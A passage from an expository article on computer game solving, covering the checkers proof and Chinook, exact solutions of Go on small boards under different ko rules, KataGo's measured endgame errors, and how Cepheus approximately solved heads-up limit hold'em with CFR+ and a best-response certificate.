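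When the team announced the solution, they said they would go on to solve all the three-move openings. The University of Alberta's *World Man-Machine Checkers Champion* page still offers games against Chinook, but lists the proof viewer and database queries as disabled. Solitaire Laboratory's *Checkers and Draughts* describes the international version of the game, played on a 10×10 board, as far from solved.

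### What Chinook's victories proved

Chinook had been the best checkers player in the world for about a decade before anyone had a proof. In 1990 it came second in the US championship without losing a game, which earned it a match against the world champion, Marion Tinsley. Tinsley won their 1992 match by four games to two, with 33 draws. According to Chang, Chinook's two wins were only the sixth and seventh games Tinsley had lost since 1950. Tinsley withdrew from a 1994 rematch because of illness after six draws, and he died the following year. Chinook won the US Open in November 1996 with 30 of a possible 32 points, according to the University of Alberta's *Historical News* page.

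Chinook's programmers knew that this was not the same as playing perfectly. Schaeffer and Lake wrote in 1996 that a game can be solved "publicly", "practically" or "provably". Checkers was publicly solved when Arthur Samuel's program won a single game against a capable player in the 1960s, and people came to believe there was nothing left to do. It was practically solved once Chinook was the best player in the world, but it had not yet been provably solved.

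There were also specific reasons for doubt. After the 1992 match, the team found errors in some of the endgame databases Chinook had used. The result of the first game had depended on the wrong values, and the team later considered Chinook lucky not to have lost it. They also found glaring errors when they tested the part of the program that scores positions. No opponent had revealed either problem by exploiting it. Alpha-beta search can hide a scoring error for years, because a wrong score affects play only if it changes the choice of move.

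People also can't learn from the proof to play as well as the solver. Murray Campbell, who helped invent the chess computer Deep Blue, told Scientific American that the solver can show whether a move wins but not why. Jaap van den Herik, a computer scientist who had seen the details, thought the results would do little to help players until researchers could turn them into rules people can follow.

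### Eleven pieces

A larger database would shorten the search, and the obvious next step was to compute all positions with 11 pieces. In *Partial Information Endgame Databases*, Björnsson, Schaeffer and Sturtevant explain why the team did not do this. There are 259 trillion such positions, more than six times as many as in all the existing databases together, and the proof would hardly ever need most of them. More than 90% of the time, when the search reached a position with 11 pieces, it had six pieces against five and at most one king on the board. Only about 300 billion positions are of that kind.

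The standard method for building an endgame database computes the useful positions last. A checker can become a king, so the method has to start with six kings against five, which never came up in the team's proof trees. It would have to compute 118 trillion positions to get the few useful ones.

Björnsson and colleagues proposed skipping the rare positions and storing bounds where the exact value is unknown. A skipped position could be a loss, a draw or a win. If a player has one move into a proven draw and another into a skipped position, the program records the player's current position as "at least a draw", which may be enough for the proof.

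They tested this on positions with five checkers on each side, whose exact values they already knew. The program could look up positions with up to nine pieces, but it had to treat every ten-piece position with a king as unknown. An exact value scored one point and a bound scored half a point. The method scored 16% of the possible points when both sides had a checker on the seventh rank, one step from becoming a king, and 100% when no checker had got past the second rank. Every bound agreed with the known values.

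The 2007 proof needed no database of positions with more than ten pieces, and nobody appears to have published a complete 11-piece database since then. Ed Gilbert, who wrote the checkers program Kingsrow, told The Checker Maven about a database he had made available for home use. It gives exact values for positions with up to ten pieces, but only if neither side has more than five.

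## Handling repetition and scoring rules: Go on small boards

Connect Four and checkers end in a win, a loss or a draw. Go ends with a score, so solving it means finding how many points the first player wins by. Positions can recur during play, and rules differ on what happens then. On the 4×7 board, the result of perfect play depends on which rule is used. Researchers have solved nearly every board with up to 30 intersections, while a full-sized board has 361.

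Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection, and Black moves first. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a block, and the empty intersections next to a block are its liberties. A player who fills a block's last liberty captures the block and removes its stones. Nobody may place a stone that ends up without a liberty. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under Chinese rules, each player then scores a point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty intersection that only their stones surround.

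Captures allow positions to recur. Suppose White captures a single black stone, and the capturing stone's only liberty is the point where the black stone stood. If Black retook at once, the board would be the same as before White's capture, and the players could repeat the two captures forever. Go players call this a ko, and the basic ko rule forbids only the immediate retake. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) uses the stricter written Chinese rule, which forbids any move that recreates any earlier board. The American and New Zealand rules use situational superko, which forbids recreating an earlier board only if the same player would be next to play as before.

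Van der Werf and Winands used the basic ko rule for their solutions. In their version, a pass lifts the ban on retaking. If play repeats in a longer cycle, the game is a tie if both sides capture the same number of stones in each cycle.

### How MIGOS finds a score

Van der Werf, van den Herik and Uiterwijk published the first version of their solver, MIGOS (short for Mini Go Solver), in *Solving Go on small boards* in 2003. The improved version dates from 2009.

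MIGOS uses komi, the points White normally receives as compensation for moving second, to turn the score into a question of who wins. On the 5×6 board, perfect play gives Black 17 points and White 13. With a komi of 3.5, Black still wins by half a point, so Black can get a margin of at least 4. With a komi of 4.5, White wins by half a point, so Black can't get more than 4. When the researchers don't know what value to expect, they can start at zero and alternate between testing whether Black wins at the lower komi and whether White wins at the higher one. If White doesn't win at the higher komi, the lower bound on Black's margin rises, and they try again from there.

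Each search uses alpha-beta, starting at a small depth and going one ply deeper each time until it produces a proof. Suppose Black has a move worth at least 8 points, and the program finds a White reply that limits Black's next candidate to 6. The program drops that candidate without examining White's other replies, because Black already has a better move.

Many searches would still be far too long if they had to continue until the players had captured every doomed stone. MIGOS can stop earlier because it identifies some stones as permanently safe. For example, a block that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent would have to fill both to capture it, and playing in either is illegal because the new stone would have no liberty. An algorithm that David Benson published in 1976 finds all blocks that would survive even if the opponent could move as often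 as they liked. MIGOS also counts the territory that such blocks securely enclose.

On a 4×5 board, for example, MIGOS might establish that 14 of the 20 points are certain to be Black's. White can then get at most 6, so Black wins by at least 8. If the search only has to prove a margin of 8, it can stop searching this position. Otherwise, it can still ignore most moves inside the secure territory, since they can't change the outcome.

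### One board with two values

In Go, reusing a stored result when a different move order leads to the same board can produce a false proof.

Suppose that in the ko described above, Black will lose a large group unless Black can retake immediately. If White has just captured, retaking would recreate the previous board, which the rules forbid, so the group dies. The same board can also arise through a different order of moves, with the white stone already in place and White's last move somewhere else. The board with the black stone has then never occurred, so Black can legally capture the white stone and save the group. The two boards are identical and Black is to move in both, but they have different values. A program that stored "the group dies" in the first case and reused it in the second would be wrong, an error known as the graph-history interaction problem.

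Under the basic ko rule, only a few facts about the past matter, such as which point is forbidden and how many players have just passed. MIGOS can store these facts with the board. Under superko, every earlier board might matter, and two games rarely share exactly the same earlier boards, so the program can reuse almost nothing. The first version of MIGOS took 1.1 hours to solve the 4×4 board under situational superko. Under the simpler rules, it took 14.8 seconds according to *Expected Work Search* (Randall, Müller and colleagues, 2024), or 3.3 seconds according to Kharma and Schintke.

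Van der Werf and Winands note that most Go programmers leave out the history and accept occasional errors. That is reasonable for a program that only has to play well, but a single such error can invalidate a proof. Van der Werf and Winands' own rules did not entirely remove the problem. On the 1×12 board, their search hit a 38-ply cycle that began 54 ply into the game, and they had to take extra precautions.

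### What careful human analysis missed

According to ICGA's *Go Information*, Van der Werf solved the 5×5 board in October 2002, showing that Black wins all 25 points by starting in the centre. His solution covered several rule sets and every opening move. A reader pointed out in a letter to the American Go Association (2005) that finding the value alone takes much less work, because once Black has played in the centre, it is enough to show that White can't keep any stones alive. This is why some smaller boards are harder to solve. The 2009 version of MIGOS solved 5×5 in 14 minutes but needed 6.7 hours for the two searches on 4×6.

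By 2009, van der Werf and Winands had solved most rectangular boards with up to 30 points. For 3×10 they proved only that Black wins by at least 6, since two months of searching on one processor produced no upper bound. They also compared their results with solutions people had worked out by hand. Ted Drange, who had published many of these, reviewed the discrepancies with van der Werf, and the two traced them to errors in the human analysis.

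| Board | Black's margin, human analysis | Black's margin, MIGOS | Depth of the lower-bound proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×7 | 5 | 21 (whole board) | 39 ply |
| 4×6 | 1 | 8 | 29 ply |
| 4×7 | 4 | 28 (whole board) | 37 ply |
| 5×6 | 0 or 2 | 4 | 27 ply |

On the 3×7 board, MIGOS found a 5-point win for Black at a depth of 23 ply. The next 15 ply brought no improvement, but at 39 ply the search found that Black can capture everything. A flawless analysis to 38 ply would therefore still have been 16 points short. Lines of play can be much longer than the number of points on the board because captures make room for new stones.

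On the other boards, the analysts had overlooked particular moves. On 4×6, the key move was Black's fifth. On 4×7, a rather similar move comes two turns later, and White can live if Black plays elsewhere. On 5×6, they had dismissed a good fifth move for Black, probably because they missed the seventh move that makes it work.

### The same boards under superko

Randall and colleagues were the first to solve 5×5 under positional superko, in 5.25 hours. To avoid false proofs, their program replays a stored proof along the new history before reusing it, and checks that every move is still legal. This check takes longer for larger proofs.

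Kharma and Schintke found a test that needs less computation. Suppose a stored proof tree shows that Black wins. If an earlier board makes one of White's replies illegal, White has fewer options and the proof still holds. The proof can fail if one of Black's own moves has become illegal, so the program compares the earlier boards with those that Black's moves in the proof would create. It must also check that the proof did not rely on a ban that no longer applies to White, and that Black has lost no stones in territory that the proof counts as secure. Their solver got the same value for the 3×7 board with and without this test, but needed 112 million steps with it and 664 billion without it.

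They also had to change the rules for recognising safe territory. In one position on a 3×3 board with a komi of 4.5, Black has just passed, and Benson's method assigns all nine points to Black. That territory is safe from invasion, but Black still needs a turn to capture the white stones inside it. White passes too, which ends the game with those stones on the board, so the count is 3–3 and White wins by the komi.

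Superko can also make apparently pointless moves matter. Under the basic ko rule, filling one's own eye never helps. But on the 1×12 board under superko, one of Black's winning proofs includes such a move, and White then captures three stones. The sacrifice changes which boards can recur later, and Black can't win without it, so a solver that skipped all such moves would have failed to find a proof.

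Kharma and Schintke solved 23 boards that nobody had solved before under positional superko, 11 of which had no known value under any rules. One of the 11 was 3×10, which Black wins by 8 points. They also confirmed the value of 4 for 5×6. Of the boards with known values under both positional superko and the rules of van der Werf and Winands, only 2×2 and 4×7 have different values. On 4×7, Black wins by 28 points under van der Werf and Winands's rules but by only 12 under positional superko.

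To find out why, Kharma and Schintke replayed the line of perfect play from 2009. All 31 moves are legal under superko, but White has a better reply to Black's 25th move than the published one. If Black then attacks in the natural way, White captures a stone in a ko and Black can't retake. Any other move that changes the board would leave Black's own group with a single liberty, so Black has to pass. White also passes, and the game ends with the white group still on the board. Under the 2009 rules, Black's pass would lift the ban on retaking and the game would continue, so Black could retake and capture everything.

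Black's best answer under superko leads to a seki, in which blocks of both colours share liberties and whoever fills one gets captured. Black then wins by 3. A player who followed the published line would risk falling 9 points short of the game value, even though the line is perfect under the rules van der Werf and Winands used.

### Attempts on 6×6 and 7×7

Nobody has published a solution for 6×6, although van der Werf and Winands expected one within five years. In 2022 the University of Alberta described a project to solve it. *Revisiting Coexistence by Seki (雙活) in the Game of Go (圍棋)* (Müller, 2024) describes the solution as still a goal and discusses the obstacles. Randall and colleagues tested their solver on 600 positions from 6×6 games and solved them in 2.3 seconds on average. However, they had chosen the earliest position in each game that their program could solve within ten seconds,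 so the result is little guide to the difficulty of solving the empty board. Kharma and Schintke estimate that their solver would need at least 10^14 steps for 6×6, or about 50 days on a machine with 192 threads, and they consider it out of reach without a major advance.

Müller identifies seki as one obstacle, because stones in a seki can be safe without two eyes, and the usual tests don't detect this. In an example on the 4×4 board, the Alberta program had to search six ply and evaluate 438 positions to confirm a seki that a human player sees immediately.

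People have also proposed values for 6×6 without proving them. In *Mini-go*, Drange gave a line in which Black wins by 4, but then reported that Bill Spight had found a better defence that cuts the margin to 1.

Other researchers have worked on a simpler question about the 7×7 board. In Killall-Go, Black places two stones on the first turn and must capture every white stone to win. White needs only one living group, with two eyes or in seki. Many experts believe that White wins. *Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning* (2023) presents a solver that proved wins for White in 16 three-move openings. A neural network guides the solver by estimating how much work a proof will take, and the solver keeps training the network on the positions it encounters. The full game was still unsolved in *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025).

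*Solving 7x7 Killall-Go with Seki Database* (Tsai, Wei and colleagues, 2024) improved this solver by adding a table of enclosed areas in which White is safe. Tsai and colleagues generated about 3 million patterns covering five to eight points and searched each one twice, once with each player moving first. A pattern is a seki if whoever moves first loses, and 254,342 of the patterns met this condition. With the table, the solver took 482 seconds to solve an opening that it had been unable to finish in a day. On two common openings, the table reduced the solving time by 10% and 18%.

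These results concern only whether White can live after a two-stone handicap, not the score of an ordinary 7×7 game. *7x7 Go is weakly solved* (Huang, 2015), a mailing-list message, reports an analysis by the professional player Li Zhe, who concluded that Black wins by 9 points. Despite the title, this was human analysis, and correspondents disagreed about which rules it applied to.

The most thorough analysis of 7×7 comes from KataGo, an open-source program that learned Go mainly by playing against itself. Its main author, David Wu, published a book of 7×7 openings in 2021, and books for boards up to 9×9 followed. To extend a book, KataGo picks a position, searches for the best move not yet in the book, and adds it. It then excludes that move too and searches again, which forces it to examine moves it would normally almost ignore. The 7×7 books put Black's margin at 9 points under Chinese-style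 scoring and 8 under Japanese-style scoring. In one line of play, a move that is as good as any other for Black under Japanese rules is a mistake under Chinese rules, because the two rule sets count points in a seki differently.

According to their notes, the KataGo books do not solve 7×7 Go in the mathematical sense. The notes do say that most of the main 7×7 lines are probably perfect, and that a program combining the book with a strong search might be close to unbeatable. They add that KataGo's assessment of the main lines hardly changed even as the book grew to 50 times its earlier size. That is encouraging, but on the 3×7 board MIGOS also found the same 5-point win at every depth from 23 to 38 ply before the result jumped to 21. KataGo's assessments have been less stable on larger boards. When the 9×9 books grew by about 70% in February 2026, some lines changed from draws to wins or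 losses.

### How often KataGo makes mistakes

Researchers can measure a strong program's errors in positions for which they know the perfect moves. Husna and Müller (2025) did this in *Analysing KataGo* with 22 difficult endgame problems from a book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each problem, White is to move and wins by half a point with perfect play, so any real mistake loses the game.

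These positions can be solved on a large board because safe stones divide what is left into small, separate areas. An exact solver analyses each area separately and calculates how much each move gains. If one move gains at least as much as every other, it is a perfect move. If the gains can't be ranked, the solver searches the remaining candidates. Husna and Müller used modified versions of the 22 problems to make the areas clearly separate. They also created easier test sets, one by recording positions from perfect play of some problems and another by removing parts of a single problem.

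The table shows the share of correct moves, averaged over five runs of each test, for KataGo's stronger network alone and with a search limited to 100 position visits.

| Test set | Positions | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Parts of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

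The easier sets often have four to ten winning moves per position, while the original problems have only one or two. So the high scores at the bottom of the table are a poor measure of how well KataGo plays hard endgames.

KataGo, with a search of 500 visits, also played matches against the exact solver. It kept the win in 90.8% of the games that started from the perfect-game positions, and in all the games from the last set. A player has to get every critical move right to keep a half-point win, so a small error rate per move can become a much larger one per game.

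A longer search did not reliably help. When Husna and Müller raised the limit in steps from 100 to 102,400 visits, the stronger network's success rate rose at first and then began to fall. In one problem, KataGo found a winning move after 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. In another, nearly all of the first 25,600 visits went to a losing move, and KataGo never evaluated the only winning move as a win.

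Husna and Müller cite a similar finding in awari, where a complete database gives the perfect moves. Two leading programs that people had considered almost perfect chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

Errors in selected endgames don't directly measure how exploitable KataGo is from the empty board, because an opponent would first have to steer the game into a position where KataGo makes an error. Other researchers have trained opponents that beat KataGo in complete games on the full board.

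## Computing a near-equilibrium and its worst-case loss: limit hold'em

In January 2015, Michael Bowling, Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Oskari Tammelin announced Cepheus, a program that plays heads-up limit Texas hold'em. If the players take each seat equally often, no opponent can win more than 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g) from it on average. The team computed its strategy by simulating play between two players who learn from their mistakes. They then proved this limit by calculating exactly how much the best possible opponent would win against that strategy.

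Each player in limit hold'em gets two private cards. Up to five public cards follow, first three together and then two one at a time. The players bet before the first public cards and again after each deal. Bets are one big blind in the first two rounds and two big blinds in the last two. An information set is a situation in which a player must make a decision, as defined by what she can see. The game has 3.19 × 10^14 information sets, or 1.38 × 10^13 after merging those that differ only in the names of the suits.

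### Why a hand has no solution of its own

The programs that solved checkers could prove the value of a position once and then use it wherever that position came up. But in poker, the right play with one hand depends on how the same player would have played her other hands. Kuhn poker, a three-card game with a one-chip ante and a single one-chip bet, is small enough to show this.

Suppose the first player always passes on her first turn. Her opponent bets whenever he has the king, and he may also bluff with the jack. If she always folds her queen to a bet, he should bluff with every jack. If she always calls with it, he should never bluff, and she loses an extra chip every time he has the king. So she has to call with the queen at random, often enough that bluffing gains him nothing.

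When he has the jack, she is equally likely to have the queen or the king. Passing costs him his one chip. Betting costs him two chips against the king. Against the queen it costs him two if she calls and wins one if she folds. If she calls with probability c, his average result from bluffing is

½ × (−2) + ½ × (1 − 3c)

This equals −1, the result of passing, when c is one third.

Now suppose she bets her king at once instead of passing. When she passes, he knows that she doesn't have the king, so if he has the jack, she must have the queen. His average result from bluffing becomes 1 − 3c, which equals −1 when c is two thirds. She should now call with the queen twice as often because she plays the king differently.

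A program therefore can't settle the queen first and the king afterwards. It has to find probabilities for every information set that fit together.

### Linear programming

The oldest method starts by listing every deterministic strategy, meaning every complete rule for play that involves no chance. In Kuhn poker each player has six information sets with two actions in each, which gives 2^6 = 64 such rules. A table of 64 rows and 64 columns then holds A(i, j), the first player's average result when she follows rule i and her opponent follows rule j. She needs a probability p(i) for each of her rules that makes her worst column as good as possible:

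maximise v, subject to Σ p(i) × A(i, j) ≥ v for every j

The probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly, and v is the game value.

The table grows too quickly to be practical for larger games. Bowling and colleagues note that Leduc hold'em, a six-card research game, has only 288 information sets but more than 10^86 deterministic strategies.

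A change of variables avoids the table. The program uses a probability for each sequence of a player's own actions instead of one for each complete rule. With the queen, the first player has four sequences: "bet", "pass", "pass, then call" and "pass, then fold". Four numbers per card makes 12, instead of 64. The numbers for "pass, then call" and "pass, then fold" must add up to the number for "pass". These conditions are all linear, so the problem is still a linear program, but its size now depends on the size of the game rather than on the number of complete rules. I. V. Romanovskii published this idea in the 1960s, and it became well known after Daphne Koller and colleagues developed it in the 1990s.

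In 2005, Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm used this method to solve Rhode Island hold'em exactly. Researchers had invented the game as a smaller test case, with one private card for each player, two public cards and three rounds of betting. Gilpin and Sandholm also wrote a program that reduced the game to 3.94 million information sets by finding its symmetries.

Limit hold'em has 1.38 × 10^13 information sets, about 3.5 million times as many. Efficient linear programming methods need memory that grows with the square of the number of information sets, and for limit hold'em that square is about 2 × 10^26. Koller and Avi Pfeffer wrote in 1997 that people would probably never solve a game as large as full-scale poker.

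### Learning from regret

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, needs memory only in proportion to the number of information sets. It finds an approximate equilibrium by having two simulated players play each other repeatedly. After each round, each player calculates how much better every available action would have done and shifts towards those that would have done better.

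The total of these differences is the action's regret. If σ_t(b) is the probability of action b in round t and v_t(b) is its value in that round, the regret for action a after T rounds is

R_T(a) = Σ over t of [ v_t(a) − Σ over b of σ_t(b) × v_t(b) ]

In the next round, the player uses a rule called regret matching. She chooses among the actions with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their regret. If three actions have regrets of 30, 10 and −50, she plays the first 75% of the time, the second 25% and the third never. If no action has positive regret, she chooses among them all with equal probability.

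*Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) gives a bound on regret that holds whatever the opponent does. If there are n actions and their values never differ by more than L in any round, no action's regret can exceed L√(nT) after T rounds. The average regret per round is then at most L√(n/T), so reducing this bound to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds.

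When both players have low average regret, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium, because one player's winnings are the other's losses. A player's total regret is what her best fixed strategy would have won against her opponent's play, minus what she actually won. Adding the two players' regrets cancels their actual winnings, leaving the sum of what a best response would win against each player's average strategy. If neither player's average regret exceeds ε, this sum is at most 2ε per game, so the exploitability averaged over the two seats is at most ε.

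That argument concerns regret over whole strategies, which are far too numerous to track. CFR instead tracks regret separately at each information set, using the counterfactual value of each action. This is the action's average result, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent lead the game to that information set, assuming the player herself tries to reach it. Her regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the regrets at all her information sets.

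In Kuhn poker, each of the six possible deals has a probability of 1/6. Suppose the first player has passed with the queen, and her opponent bets every king and half of his jacks. The counterfactual values of her two actions are

- calling: 1/6 × ½ × 2 − 1/6 × 2 = −1/6
- folding: −1/6 × ½ − 1/6 = −1/4

Calling is better than folding by 1/12 of a chip. If she has been calling half the time, this round adds 1/24 to her regret for calling and subtracts 1/24 from her regret for folding. If this is the first round, she calls every time in the next one. Her opponent's regret for bluffing then falls. The two strategies can keep swinging back and forth, which is why CFR's guarantee applies to the average strategy over all rounds and not to the latest one.

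By 2012, researchers had used CFR to solve simplified versions of limit hold'em with up to 3.8 × 10^10 information sets. The full game was several hundred times larger.

### What CFR+ changes

Tammelin (2014), in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*, proposed the version that made the full game possible. He worked outside any university, and *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes him as a hobbyist. His main change is to reset negative regret to zero after each round. In place of the regret, the program stores

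Q_t(a) = max( Q_(t−1)(a) + v_t(a) − Σ over b of σ_t(b) × v_t(b), 0 )

The player then chooses each action in proportion to Q. Tammelin called this rule regret matching+.

Suppose a player who can call or fold has a regret of −50 for calling and 30 for folding, so she always folds. The opponent's play then changes so that calling is 10 better than folding in every round. Under ordinary CFR, her regret for calling rises by 10 a round, but she does not call until it is above zero. CFR+ never stores the −50, so her regret for calling starts from zero.

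| Round | CFR: regret for calling | CFR: how often she calls | CFR+: stored value for calling | CFR+: how often she calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −50 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | −40 | 0% | 10 | 25% |
| 3 | −30 | 0% | 17.5 | 39% |
| 4 | −20 | 0% | 23.6 | 50% |
| 5 | −10 | 0% | 28.6 | 61% |
| 6 | 0 | 0% | 32.6 | 72% |
| 7 | 10 | 25% | 35.3 | 87% |

The CFR+ value rises more slowly after the second round because she already calls some of the time, so calling every time would gain her less. Folding also loses value as she shifts away from it. By the time she first calls under CFR, she already calls 87% of the time under CFR+.

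CFR+ differs from CFR in other ways too. It updates the players in turn, so that the second player responds to the first player's new strategy. It goes through the whole game in every round, whereas most CFR programs update only a random sample of it. When it computes an average strategy, it gives later rounds more weight, so round 100 counts 100 times as much as round 1.

Regret matching+ has the same worst-case limit on regret as regret matching, so this limit can't explain why it is faster. Tammelin and colleagues offer a partial explanation by measuring a player's regret against a strategy that may switch actions during play. If that strategy switches only once, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds under regret matching, but only with the square root of that number under regret matching+.

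In tests on a game where each player had two choices, CFR took 3,539 rounds to reach an exploitability of 0.001, and CFR+ took 343. In random games with 1,000 choices per player, CFR took 510 rounds to reach the same level and CFR+ took 83. CFR+ reached 0.0001 in those larger games after 331 rounds, while CFR had not reached it after 10,000.

### The Cepheus computation

CFR would have needed 262 TB to store the regrets and the average strategy for limit hold'em at four bytes per number. The team compressed the regrets to less than 11 TB. They also computed an average strategy, which took another 6 TB, but later discarded it.

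CFR+ makes compression easier because many of the stored values are exactly zero. The program also multiplied the values by a scaling factor and rounded them to whole numbers. It then arranged similar public cards and similar private hands next to each other, predicted each value from the ones before it, and stored only the prediction errors.

Rounding too coarsely would have kept the strategy from becoming accurate enough. Tammelin and colleagues tried 11 scaling factors on Rhode Island hold'em, and CFR+ failed to reach an exploitability of 1 mbb/g within 2,000 rounds with four of them. A coarse scale could even increase the memory needed, because the computation took longer and the regrets grew larger during that time.

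The team divided the game at the end of the second betting round. The betting can reach that point in 63 ways, and there are 1,755 essentially different sets of three public cards, which makes 110,565 parts. One machine handled the start of the game. In each iteration, it sent the other 199 machines the probabilities that each player would reach each part with each private hand. They updated their parts and sent back the values of those hands. Each machine kept its share of the data compressed on its own disk and unpacked only a little at a time.

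A round took 61 minutes on average. The team stopped after 1,579 rounds and 68.5 days, having used about 900 core-years of computation on 4,800 processor cores.

### Calculating the best response

Finding a best response is much easier than solving the game because one player's strategy is fixed. The responder can choose an action at each information set separately, working back from the end of the game.

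In Kuhn poker, suppose the first player always passes and then calls any bet with the king or queen, but folds the jack. Her opponent knows this, and he also knows that she is equally likely to have either of the two cards he doesn't have:

- With the king, he wins 1 chip by passing. If he bets, he wins 1 from the jack and 2 from the queen, an average of 1.5, so he bets.
- With the queen, he breaks even by passing. If he bets, he wins 1 from the jack and loses 2 to the king, an average loss of 0.5, so he passes.
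- With the jack, he loses 1 by passing and 2 by betting, so he passes.

His average over the three cards is (1.5 + 0 − 1) / 3, or 1/6 of a chip per game. If she calls with the queen only a third of the time, his average with the king falls to 7/6 and bluffing with the jack still gains him nothing. He then wins 1/18 of a chip per game, which is the value of Kuhn poker for the second player. Always calling with the queen therefore costs her 1/6 − 1/18, or 1/9 of a chip per game, against an opponent who knows about it.

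For years, the same calculation seemed impossible for limit hold'em. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, counted 9.17 × 10^17 game states. Visiting each state once would take about ten years at three billion a second. The paper presents four ways to speed up the calculation without changing its result.

The biggest speedup comes from looking up the tested player's probabilities once, rather than again for each hand the responder could hold, as the usual method does. One lookup is enough because she can't see his cards, so her probabilities are the same whichever hand he has. The new program follows only the bets and public cards, which both players can see, and keeps a list of the probability of each private hand she could hold, up to 1,326 in all. Johanson and colleagues estimated that this made the calculation about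 110 times faster.

They also found a faster way to compare hands at the end of a game. Once all five public cards are known, each player has 1,081 possible hands, and comparing every pair takes more than a million steps. The program instead sorts the hands by strength, then goes through the responder's hands from weakest to strongest. It keeps running totals of how likely the other player is to have a weaker, equal or stronger hand, and these change only a little from one hand to the next.

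Those totals include some impossible hands, because the two players can't hold the same card. The program subtracts every opposing hand that contains either of the responder's cards. This removes the hand with both cards twice, so the program adds it back once. This method is 7.7 times faster than comparing every pair of hands.

The other two speedups come from symmetry and parallel computing. If the strategy under test treats equivalent suits alike, the program needs to examine only one version of each set of public cards, which makes the tree 21.5 times smaller. The program can also split everything after the first betting round into 24,570 independent parts. Each takes about four and a half minutes on average, so the whole calculation takes 76 days on one processor or just over a day on 72.

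### Bounds on the value of the game

Bowling and colleagues applied this calculation to Cepheus's strategy for each seat. Against a best response, Cepheus earns 87.7 mbb/g as dealer and loses 89.7 mbb/g in the other seat.

The dealer's value v lies between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g, and the shortfalls in the two seats are v − 87.7 and 89.7 − v. These sum to about 2 whatever v is, so they average about 1. The unrounded average is 0.986 mbb/g, just below the team's target of 1. The bounds also prove that the dealer has an advantage, as players had long believed.

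### A measurement instead of a convergence theorem

Cepheus plays the strategy from the final round of the computation. The theory behind CFR and CFR+ applies only to the average of the strategies from many rounds, so it doesn't guarantee that the final strategy is close to an equilibrium.

Tammelin noticed in 2014 that the latest CFR+ strategy usually approaches an equilibrium without averaging, or nearly does, but he had no proof. The team saw the same thing in Rhode Island hold'em and again during the Cepheus run. They also computed an average strategy for limit hold'em, but dropped it after measuring it and finding it more exploitable than the latest strategy.

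Even for the average, the theorem would have been useless as a certificate at this scale. Tammelin and colleagues proved that the weighted average from CFR+ is an ε-equilibrium with

ε = 2 × N × L × √k / √T

Here N is the number of information sets, L is the range of possible results and k is the largest number of actions at any information set. In limit hold'em, N is 1.38 × 10^13 and k is 3. Even if L were one big blind, the bound after 1,579 rounds would be more than a trillion big blinds per game.

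The proof also had a gap. It relied on the link between low regret and equilibrium, but an erratum in *Online Convex Optimization for Sequential Decision Processes and Extensive-Form Games* (2018) pointed out that this link can fail when the players take turns updating.

In *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates*, Burch, Moravcik and Schmid (2018) restate the counterexample as a small game. Two players each choose 0 or 1, and the first wins a point from the second if both choose 1. Suppose each alternates between 0 and 1. The program computes the first player's regret when their choices match, and it is zero because she can't do better than match him. The program then updates her choice before computing the second player's regret. Their choices now always differ, so he never loses a point and his regret is also zero. But each player's average strategy is to choose 1 half the time. These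 strategies are not an equilibrium, because he would sometimes lose a point and could avoid this by always choosing 0.

Burch and colleagues repaired the proof by showing that an update in CFR+ never makes a player's strategy worse against the opponent's current one. In the counterexample, the first player's updates make her strategy worse because she keeps switching from 1 to 0 while her opponent is playing 1. The repair restored the original limit for the weighted average.

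The gap never affected the claim about Cepheus, because the best-response calculation tests the finished strategy, however it was produced. The calculation would also have shown any damage from rounding the stored values. The certificate still depends on the best-response program being correct.

Cepheus's strategy settles some arguments among poker players and contradicts some of their habits. As dealer, it just calls on the first action of the game only 0.06% of the time. Many strong players make the last permitted raise of the first round with a wide range of hands, but Cepheus as dealer does this less than 0.01% of the time even with two aces. In the other seat, it folds fewer hands than most people do. Another equilibrium strategy might differ, so these choices are not necessarily the only correct ones.

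### How earlier programs compare

Cepheus also let programmers test older programs against a nearly perfect opponent. Most of these programs had come from solving an abstraction, a smaller game in which the program treats similar hands as the same. Programmers hoped that a good strategy for the smaller game would be hard to exploit in the real one, but they had no way to check this until 2011.

The table shows the University of Alberta's programs. The Hyperborean programs competed in the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Polaris played professionals, narrowly losing in 2007 and narrowly winning in 2008. All figures are in mbb/g, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

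| Program | Loss to its best response | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298.1 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Polaris 2007 | 275.9 | 26.2 ± 3.0 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |
| Cepheus 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

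Hyperborean 2009 did better against Cepheus than any earlier program, but it was by far the most exploitable program in the table. An opponent playing the best response to it could win 23 times as much from it as Cepheus did. Its programmers had solved a large abstraction in separate fragments, which allowed finer distinctions between hands but did not guarantee that the fragments would fit together.

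CFR-BR used the same abstraction as Hyperborean 2011, but its programmers looked for the strategy with the lowest exploitability in the real game instead of solving the smaller, abstract game. Its exploitability was almost two thirds lower than Hyperborean 2011's, but it did no better against Cepheus.

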